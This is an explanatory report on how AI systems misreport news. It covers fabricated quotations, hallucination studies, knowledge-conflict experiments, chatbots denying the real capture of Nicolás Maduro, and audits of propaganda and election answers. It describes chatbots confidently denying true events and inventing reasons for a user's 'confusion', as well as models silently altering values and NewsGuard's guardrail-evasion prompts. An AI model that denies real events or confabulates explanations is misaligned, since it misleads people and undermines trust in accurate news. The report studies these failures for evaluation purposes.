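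A related problem is that a model can write a plausible summary of a news story it has not read, because the story's web address often contains most of the headline. In June 2026 Apple tried abstention as a remedy. Mendes (2026), in *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs*, reported a new instruction for Siri, Apple's assistant, to refuse clearly when a user asks it to summarise the page at a web address.

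### Paraphrases that became quotations

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article attributed the remark to a speech in March. The editors later explained in a note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which he did not call them turncoats.

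The tool changed the form of the information more than its substance. Changing a pronoun and adding quotation marks can turn a summary of a politician's opinion into a quotation, which political stories very often have at that point. The quotation also matched what Poilievre could be expected to say, so a reporter who knew his politics well had little reason to doubt it. Knowledge of the subject helps an editor spot an absurd claim, but it may have made this quotation easier to accept.

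A reader appears to have questioned the quotation on 15 April in a reply to the reporter's social media post, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a Walrus article reposted by Unpublished. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the correction to 1 May.

A different kind of substitution appeared in the Sacramento Bee that April, after McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent, which rewrites finished articles for new audiences, rewrote a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence in the new version conflated the experiences of different women, CJR reported. The original reporters reviewed that version and missed the error. A McClatchy executive described the problem more mildly, saying an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement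 came from.

A model can write a false sentence using only details from the source if it attaches one of them to the wrong person. This error is especially likely in stories with several similar witnesses, because the surrounding words do little to indicate which detail belongs to whom.

### Errors in texts written from data

Controlled experiments count the errors in all the texts a model produces, not only those that somebody happened to notice.

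Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested models on tasks similar to automated newswriting. They collected new data so that the models could not have seen the correct texts in training. The models wrote weather forecasts, ice hockey reports, phone descriptions, captions for health charts and short descriptions of people or things, with 100 test records for each task. Kasner and Dušek instructed them to use only facts that followed from the data.

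The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One hundred paid annotators marked the errors in the 2,000 resulting texts. They found at least one error in 86% of Llama 2's texts, 81% of Mistral's, 76% of Zephyr's and 61% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also marked the same texts and found more.

The annotators often disagreed about which exact words were wrong, so the detailed counts are less certain than the overall result. They agreed much more about which kinds of text contained the most errors. Weather forecasts, which drew on the longest and most complex records, had more than eight errors each on average. Descriptions of people and things drew on short, simple records and rarely contradicted them, with 0.11 such errors per text. But the models tended to add to these short records, making about one statement per text that the data could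 not confirm.

The models filled gaps most clearly when units were missing. If a record gave the wind speed as 2.27 with no unit, a model would usually guess one. If the figure is in metres per second and the model writes kilometres per hour, the forecast understates the wind by a factor of 3.6 but still reads normally. A template would print the number without a unit, and somebody would notice. The models guessed the unit of temperature correctly more often, because 11 degrees in a European forecast is obviously Celsius. Kasner and Dušek fixed the problem by adding units to the data before the main test.

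When the models were given a sample text to imitate, they copied people and things from it into texts about other subjects. A newsroom that gives a model last quarter's story as a style guide takes the same risk.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same university in Prague, repeated the general approach with nine open models. The models turned 2,847 short records about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated each text's faithfulness to its record from 1 to 5. In English, the two largest models averaged 4.97 and the three smallest 4.70. In Upper Sorbian, the largest scored 4.85 and the smallest 1.43, often because they wrote in the wrong language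 or copied the record unchanged.

One judge model, Kimi K3, found invented information in fewer than 1% of the large models' texts. A second, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found it in 3% to 11%, depending on whether the model that wrote the text had classed the record as true. Kimi K3 agreed much more closely with human scores, so its figure is probably more accurate. Even the higher figures are much better than the results for the 2024 models, which added about one uncheckable statement to every short description, although the two studies used different records and counted differently.

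*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) provides further evidence for this. It had models explore datasets and report what they found, then measured the share of findings with true information that could not have come from the data, a sign that the model had drawn on its memory. The share was zero for most models, about 1% for GPT-5.2 and about 4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This measure leaves out false additions and misread figures, so it covers only one of the errors that Kasner and Dušek counted.

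### When the source contradicts what the model learned

A surprising report can conflict with something a model learned in training. The model may adopt the report, reject it in favour of what it learned, or flag the conflict. It should adopt the report if it is true and reject it if the source is mistaken, but a flag would help an editor in either case.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often six models adopted or rejected such reports. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, dates, names, places and news. The 238 news questions came from Associated Press stories published in March 2024 and had numerical answers. Each model answered every question twice, first from memory and then with a document that contained the answer. The researchers also altered the documents, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to 100 years and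 replacing names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

The table shows what the models did when either their own answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Followed a false document | Kept its own correct answer | Followed a correct document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
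| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |

These 2024 models were much better at accepting a true correction than at resisting a false one. On the news questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9% without the article to 97% with the correct article. A newsroom can therefore expect a model to report most new facts correctly from an accurate press release, but the model would often repeat a false alert too.

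The models were less likely to repeat a false value from a document when it was further from their own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. When the document said 45, the model answered 45, but when it said 300, the model went back to 20. Another question was about the year a politician became chairman of a committee. The correct year was 1976, and GPT-4o's own answer was 1975. It repeated 1965 from the document, but not 1899 or 2053. When the document said 1987, it answered 1977, which was neither in the document nor its earlier answer.

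This resembles a range check, except that GPT-4o replaced the value it rejected instead of alerting anyone. In one altered document, the tennis player Sandy Gumulya's name was changed to "Sandy Bubbleyumya", and the model answered "Sandy Gumulya". The correction was helpful because the strange name was false, but the same tendency could replace a player's real name with a more familiar one if the real name were unusual.

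For every ten-point rise in the probability that a model gave to its answer from memory, the chance that it followed the document also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The riskiest surprises are therefore probably changes to well-known facts, such as a new name for a famous company, because the training text repeats the old fact many times. The score of a local football match is probably less risky because the model has no old version to recall.

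GPT-4 followed documents more often when told to rely only on them, and less often when told to use its judgement. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between GPT-4o's two answers automatically, by putting the model's probabilities for them on a common scale and comparing these. Overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, and the rate of following false documents fell by about two-thirds. But the rate of ignoring correct documents rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. In a newsroom, some of those ignored documents would be true reports of surprising events.

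By 2026, models writing from data showed much less of this conflict. Kochelka and colleagues made false versions of their records by replacing names, places and dates with others of the same type, and fictional versions by replacing them with invented ones. Across the nine models, Kimi K3, which served as the judge, scored texts from false records only 0.05 points lower on the five-point scale than texts from true ones. For the large models, texts from false records averaged 4.92 and texts from true ones 4.94. Compared with human scores, Kimi K3's scores favoured texts from true records, so even this small difference may come from the judge.

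Better models explain only part of the change. A model is more likely to repeat whatever a record contains when it is told to put the record into words than when it is asked a question, which calls for a true answer. Kochelka and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze in which the framing of the task changed how models handled conflicts between the text they were given and what they had in memory. The Czech and Slovak facts were also obscure, so the models often had no competing answer in memory. Obscurity is not a full explanation, however, because the large models wrote up records they themselves classed as false almost as faithfully as those they classed as true.

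Some exceptions remained. Llama 4 Scout was given a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, to 2013. It wrote 1620, although it was instructed to keep every value exactly. When it was given 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, it rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born. Both responses were errors under the experiment's rules, but an editor would prefer the second because it reveals the fault in the data, whereas the silent change to 1620 hides it.

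A model perfectly faithful to its source would turn the 2017 alert about Santa Barbara into a fluent story about an earthquake that had not happened. The writing instructions did not ask for warnings, and a second version forbade them, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have flagged a false record if asked. In a separate task, Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the records into true, false and fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and the smallest did little better than chance. For local facts like these, a model's memory is a weak basis for deciding which stories to hold back.

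## What chatbots say about events after their training

A chatbot asked about today's news starts with less information than most newsroom software. It receives only the question, while an earnings program receives a record and a summariser receives an article. If the event happened after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which it has no training data), the facts have to come from retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use in its answer.

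### From question to answer

A chatbot with web search first decides whether to search. If it does, it sends queries to a search engine and gets pages back. The model then writes an answer using the question, the pages and what it learned in training.

Chatbots don't search the web for every question, because searching uses computing power and keeps the user waiting. Companies use routing software to predict, from the question and its context, whether the answer needs a search. They don't disclose how the software works, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

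A new event can cause an error at any step in answering a question. Without a search, the model answers from its training data, which predates the event. A search may return old pages or pages about a similar event. Even when given the right page, the model may still answer from its training data, as some models did in the ClashEval experiments.

Deciding whether to search is easy for last night's football score but harder for facts that seldom change. Suppose an office changes hands every eight years (96 months) on average. The chance of a change in the 16 months after a model's cutoff is then about 1 − e^(−16/96), or 15%. A system that never searched would nearly always be right if people asked about the office equally often throughout those months. But people ask far more often in the week when the holder dies or loses power, when every answer from memory is wrong.

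*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes how three chatbots named the wrong pope. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. At the end of May, journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was, and each named Francis. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, with a link to a Wikipedia page, so it had found the fact it needed and made the error when it wrote the answer.

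### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because those are the versions most people use. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

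ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and said Maduro was still in power. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes WIRED's article at length, reports that ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and a tendency to mistake sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity likewise said that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

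The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly. He added that accurate reports already existed when WIRED asked, so a search could have found them.

ChatGPT's answer contained two kinds of error. The statement that Maduro was in power was out of date, though it had been true when the model's training data ended. The explanation of the user's confusion was false, and ChatGPT confabulated it without any information about where the user had heard of the capture. This second error was more harmful because it encouraged a correctly informed reader to distrust accurate news.

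The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. WIRED had used a version with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center therefore concluded that old training data could not be the real limit, and that the system was deciding inconsistently when to search.

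This is the most likely explanation, but one answer on each date can't prove it. On 3 January, ChatGPT might have searched and found only older pages. OpenAI might also have fixed this particular problem, as Marcus suspected when ChatGPT seemed to handle the subject properly a couple of hours after WIRED's test. Under all three explanations, the fault was in the system around the model.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave WIRED a more specific reason, saying that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. According to the Tow Center, something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on stale data. The system thus put less work into a question it had flagged as suspicious, whereas at the Washington Post, an impossible Olympic score prompted a message to a reporter.

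The problem continued beyond the first few hours after an event. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the prize. She had won it the previous year, and plenty of news coverage was available. ChatGPT made a false claim about the prize and stuck to it when challenged.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

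WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model isn't trained on events after its cutoff, and reminded readers that chatbots' information is likely to be out of date. Marcus argued more broadly that language models are inherently unreliable on anything new.

The Tow Center called the failure a "product defect". OpenAI advertises that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. Such features are meant to answer straightforward questions about current events. WIRED's advice also requires users to guess when the software hasn't searched, because they can't see the signals that determine whether it does.

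WIRED was right about a language model working alone, but people were using a product that included a search tool, so the Tow Center's view is stronger. Marcus's general claim is harder to defend because two of the four services avoided the error. Still, as long as searching takes time and costs money, routing software will sometimes skip a search it should have made, so the word "defect" may wrongly suggest a bug that engineers can fix permanently.

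The model could also have failed more safely by giving the unhelpful but true answer that its information ended in September 2024 and that it could not confirm the report.

### How broadcasters rated the answers

The Maduro test involved one question. In the much larger EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 standard questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Bad sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

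Sourcing problems explain most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers and a sourcing problem in 72%. All four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

Answers about fast-changing subjects had more problems. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An earthquake's death toll can rise for weeks, and earlier figures stay online in articles that were correct when published. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. The resulting answer can contain figures that were each correct at some point but together don't match the situation on any one date.

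The study also found a denial similar to ChatGPT's answer about Maduro. Two American astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Asked in Finnish why the astronauts had been stuck, Gemini answered that no such thing had happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The answer was unusual, since the astronaut question was among those that caused the fewest problems.

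The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including the standard set and extra ones that broadcasters added. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have said "we don't know".

The broadcasters were not neutral judges, because they were rating how AI companies used their own journalism and, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), are pressing regulators to act. The 45% also includes many answers whose facts were right but whose sources were poor. In a separate comparison of answers to BBC questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round, which the BBC had collected in December 2024, to 37% of 237 in the second. The answers improved even though the BBC had used paid versions of at least some assistants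 in the first round and the second round used free ones.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which was based on chatbot answers by then more than a year old.

### 2,100 questions about the day's news

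*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study led by Stanford University researchers, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each with five options. One question was about the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in the Indian city of Kanpur. All six chatbots answered the same 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

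| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high for events that the BBC had reported the same day. On an earlier test with weekly news questions, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024, although the questions were not directly comparable.

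The researchers also switched off web search for the questions in English. Scores fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so a score of 57% corresponds to a *k* of about 46%. Many questions concerned people and places covered in the models' training data, so a chatbot that hasn't searched can often work out a likely answer and seem well informed about today's news, even if it is wrong almost half the time.

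Retrieval failures caused most of the 1,497 errors in the main test. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot didn't find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. That figure came from a real source but was wrong for the question. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

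Only 123 of the errors (8.2%), or about 1% of all answers, occurred because a model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs. So Copilot's error about the pope seems to be a rare type, at least for ordinary news in 2026. These shares are approximate because three language models classified the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with between 88.9% and 91.3% in each of the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Local journalists are often the first to report an unexpected event. If the search engine doesn't find their reports, the chatbot may answer from an older English page about the same place. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United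 States, which may have made the problem look worse than it is for users in India.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, warns that multiple-choice questions overstate the chatbots' accuracy. On 6 April the team asked one day's questions with and without the five answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% to 71% without. The BBC is also easier to find online than most news outlets, although it blocks some AI companies, which probably disadvantages those that comply. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and came first, but its lead over Grok 4 was less than one point, too small to mean much. The researchers did not test people on the same questions.

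The study also provides little evidence about how chatbots decide whether to search, and a decision not to search probably caused the Maduro error. The study's prompts included the date and a request for sources. The chatbots cited at least one web page in 85% to 98% of their answers, so they nearly always searched. WIRED's question, as Slashdot quotes it, included neither a date nor a request for sources. A chatbot could therefore score well on the Stanford test and still occasionally flatly deny that a major event happened.

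### Questions with one false detail

People who ask about the news often get a detail wrong. To test how chatbots respond, Suzgun and colleagues based questions on real stories from the BBC's service for the United States and Canada, changing one fact in each question. They put 100 of these questions to four chatbots over four days and added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

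One question was about the identities of the six people who survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine others. One of the options, six friends and three mountain guides, accurately described the dead. A chatbot that matched the words of the article without checking whom they described would have chosen it, even though it lists nine people and the question was about six.

On ordinary questions, the four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96%. The table shows how they did with the altered ones.

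| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than chance, which was about 17%. The other results show that noticing a falsehood and answering correctly are partly separate abilities. Claude noticed the false detail in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the error and still chose a wrong option. In at least 11 cases, Grok chose the right answer without pointing out the error. The researchers think Grok's searches often found the correct facts anyway.

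Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The paper describes a right answer partly as recovering the true facts and partly as abstaining. Another question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure, 53%, came instead from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that pointed out that the question named the wrong organisation and then chose 53% would apparently have lost the point, even though a reader would have learned more from it than from "Insufficient information to answer".

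For a newsroom or a reader, noticing the error may be the more useful ability. A warning gives the person a reason to check, as Claude's error message did for the Ars Technica reporter. Without a warning, even a correct answer leaves the person's mistaken belief in place. The researchers describe the low scores as a probe of the chatbots' limits and don't claim that real users' mistakes would cause as many errors.

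### False stories and true surprises

In mid-July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. The results appear in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

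On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that Ukraine had not bombed it.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

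This comparison covered only complete failures. Some chatbots repeated a false story and added a doubt further down. NPR counted these answers as "muddled" rather than as successful debunkings. Meta AI, for instance, accepted a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that the questions were rare and atypical, and that many of the failed answers included useful context and links.

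The more serious limitation is that every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising event would have got a perfect score. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and WIRED's question about Maduro both assume that something dramatic has happened. If Maduro's capture had been a rumour, ChatGPT's firm denial would have counted as a success. As with the earthquake alerts, only outside evidence can distinguish a true surprise from a false one. A fair test would include both real and false events, and report how often a chatbot denies the real ones and how often it accepts the false ones.

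The best answers in NPR's test cited evidence. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, a claim readers can check. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it gave only general reasons why people get confused, which would have fitted any event. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer.

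A good answer also depends on what other people have published. One of the researchers NPR interviewed, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case in the first hours after an unexpected event. Later corrections do not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after it had written about them, and several models gave misinformation both times.

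NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That test used only ten claims, while NPR's used fifteen and a different set of chatbots, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the problem got better between January and July. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that by 2025 chatbots answered all of NewsGuard's questions instead of declining many of them, which gave them more chances to make such errors.

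### Election questions in autumn 2026

The largest tests from autumn 2026 concerned the American midterm elections. An analysis commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good covered 151,872 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine gave to common voter questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported large differences between the platforms, and between answers to questions in English and Spanish.

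In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

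This ranking reverses the one from January, when Claude avoided the error about Maduro and ChatGPT made it. A chatbot's performance on one kind of news is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another, and a ranking may not last because companies often change their models and search systems.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county, and Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of them in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites that seemed to have been made with AI. If a chatbot compares two such sites, they may agree only because similar models made the same mistake.

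Official websites publish election dates and candidate lists well in advance, but chatbots still gave wrong answers about them in October 2026. Better models had not removed the retrieval problem that Suzgun and colleagues found in February. Giving a wrong deadline is a different kind of error from denying that a president has been captured, so the election tests can't show whether the models released that autumn would search before denying an unexpected event.

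## Which newsroom safeguards carry over to language models

Range checks, second sources, lists of special cases and held drafts let a newsroom stop a doubtful story before readers see it. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked, so developers have to build any safeguard into the system. The table pairs each newsroom safeguard with its closest counterpart for language models.

| Newsroom safeguard | Counterpart for a language model | Where the match fails |
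|---|---|---|
| Range check | Comparing figures and quotations with the source | A model has no fixed list of fields to check |
| Confirmation from a second source | Searching for independent reports | Thousands of web pages can repeat one false report |
| List of cases that need a person | Compulsory web search on certain subjects | Somebody has to foresee the subject |
| Draft held for an editor | Abstention, or referral to a person | The model learned its confidence from familiar cases, and its user is rarely an editor |

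### Checking figures against the source

A range check works on an earnings feed because profit per share is always in the same field. A language model's answer might contain a death toll, a court date and a politician's age, and nobody can set limits in advance for every kind of number. If the model worked from a document, software can instead check that each figure and quotation in the answer appears there.

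Checking that each number in a story appears in its source doesn't catch a real figure used in the wrong place. In July 2026 Netflix reported quarterly revenue of $12.56 billion and forecast $12.86 billion. A model that swapped the two would get both facts wrong, but both numbers would still match the source. Software has to compare meanings to catch the swap, and that usually takes a second language model, which can also make mistakes.

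When a chatbot searches the web, readers can compare its answer with its sources by following the links, provided the links support the answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of these were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Still, if a summary makes nine claims and each independently has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65%. Google replied that the summaries sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches run in the background. An unsupported claim may therefore be true, but readers can't confirm it from the links.

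Even a perfect match with the source can't expose a false alert like the one about Santa Barbara in 2017.

### Finding a second source

A chatbot with web search can look for independent reports within seconds and in many languages, much as an editor can check an earthquake alert against tweets. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. An AI tool found the debunking and summarised it for him, which few editors could have done.

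However, the number of pages that agree on a claim is a poor measure of whether it has been confirmed. In 2024 the Pravda network, a propaganda operation, published 3.6 million articles that spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) concluded that chatbots seemed to treat frequent repetition as a sign of reliability, and that some gave hoax sites the same weight as fact-checks.

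A source can also look more independent than it is. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. It found that 81 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site made to resemble a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources. A partisan site may report a fact correctly, so the audit measured the quality of sourcing, not the number of false answers.

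Developers can restrict a chatbot to sources they trust. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard, giving each 60 prompts based on 20 false claims. Google's Gemini Live repeated a false claim 14 times and ChatGPT Voice 13 times, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. Amazon attributed the result partly to its partnerships, including those with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers.

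Good sources probably helped, but the test can't separate their effect from the effect of Amazon's other guardrails, which the company doesn't fully disclose. A third of the prompts asked for a script that presented the false claim as true, and an assistant that refuses to write fake news bulletins would pass those prompts regardless of its sources. Like NPR's test, this one didn't include any surprising but true claims for Alexa+ to confirm.

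A second source also has to exist when the user asks. Witnesses to an earthquake post within seconds, but a fact-check of a political rumour can take days. In June 2025, chatbots repeated 94 false claims in 330 responses, and NewsGuard (2025) explained that false stories about fast-moving events had spread before accurate reporting was available. NewsGuard uses the term "data voids" (quoted in Euronews, 2025) for cases where only the people spreading a falsehood have published anything. It says repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots start to cite newly published debunkings. But Full Fact repeated its questions and found that waiting doesn't always help.

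### Compulsory search

AP kept lists of companies whose results a reporter had to look at, whatever the data feed contained. Similarly, a developer could require a chatbot to search the web for every question about wars, elections, deaths or heads of government instead of letting routing software decide. ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro without searching, and this rule would have made it search first. In the Stanford test, scores fell steeply without web search, which suggests that skipping a search can make answers much worse.

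After NPR told Microsoft which queries had produced bad AI summaries, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries. This keeps the same errors from recurring, but the next false story will lead to different queries. A list of broad subjects would cover more, but AP's experience suggests it would still have gaps. For example, a question about a small company's chief executive might not count as current affairs until the executive is arrested. Searching for every question would close these gaps, but it would take more computing power and slow down answers.

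Search also can't supply an answer that nobody has published. When it finds nothing conclusive, the remaining safeguard is to hold the answer back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model with web search still has an incentive to guess in this situation, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Coverage and selective risk

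A system that refuses every question never makes an error, so an error rate alone can't show whether it abstains well. Researchers therefore use two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

Abstention is useful if the system withholds mostly wrong answers, because the error rate among the answers it still gives (selective risk) then falls along with the share of questions it answers (coverage). Withholding answers at random lowers coverage but leaves selective risk about the same.

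A system can also have both low coverage and high risk. In NPR's test, Google showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, yet Bing's summaries were the ones that mostly failed to debunk the false stories. The companies disclose little about when summaries appear, but showing fewer of them evidently did not keep enough of the bad ones out of Bing's results.

NewsGuard's audits of chatbots are a rare public record of how often they refuse questions about the news. In each audit, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and write three prompts about each. One asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes it is true, and one imitates somebody trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's guardrails. Testing ten chatbots produces 300 responses, which the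 analysts class as debunking the claim, repeating it or not responding. An answer such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" counts as a non-response.

The table combines results from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
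|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Refused or did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Coverage | 69% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |

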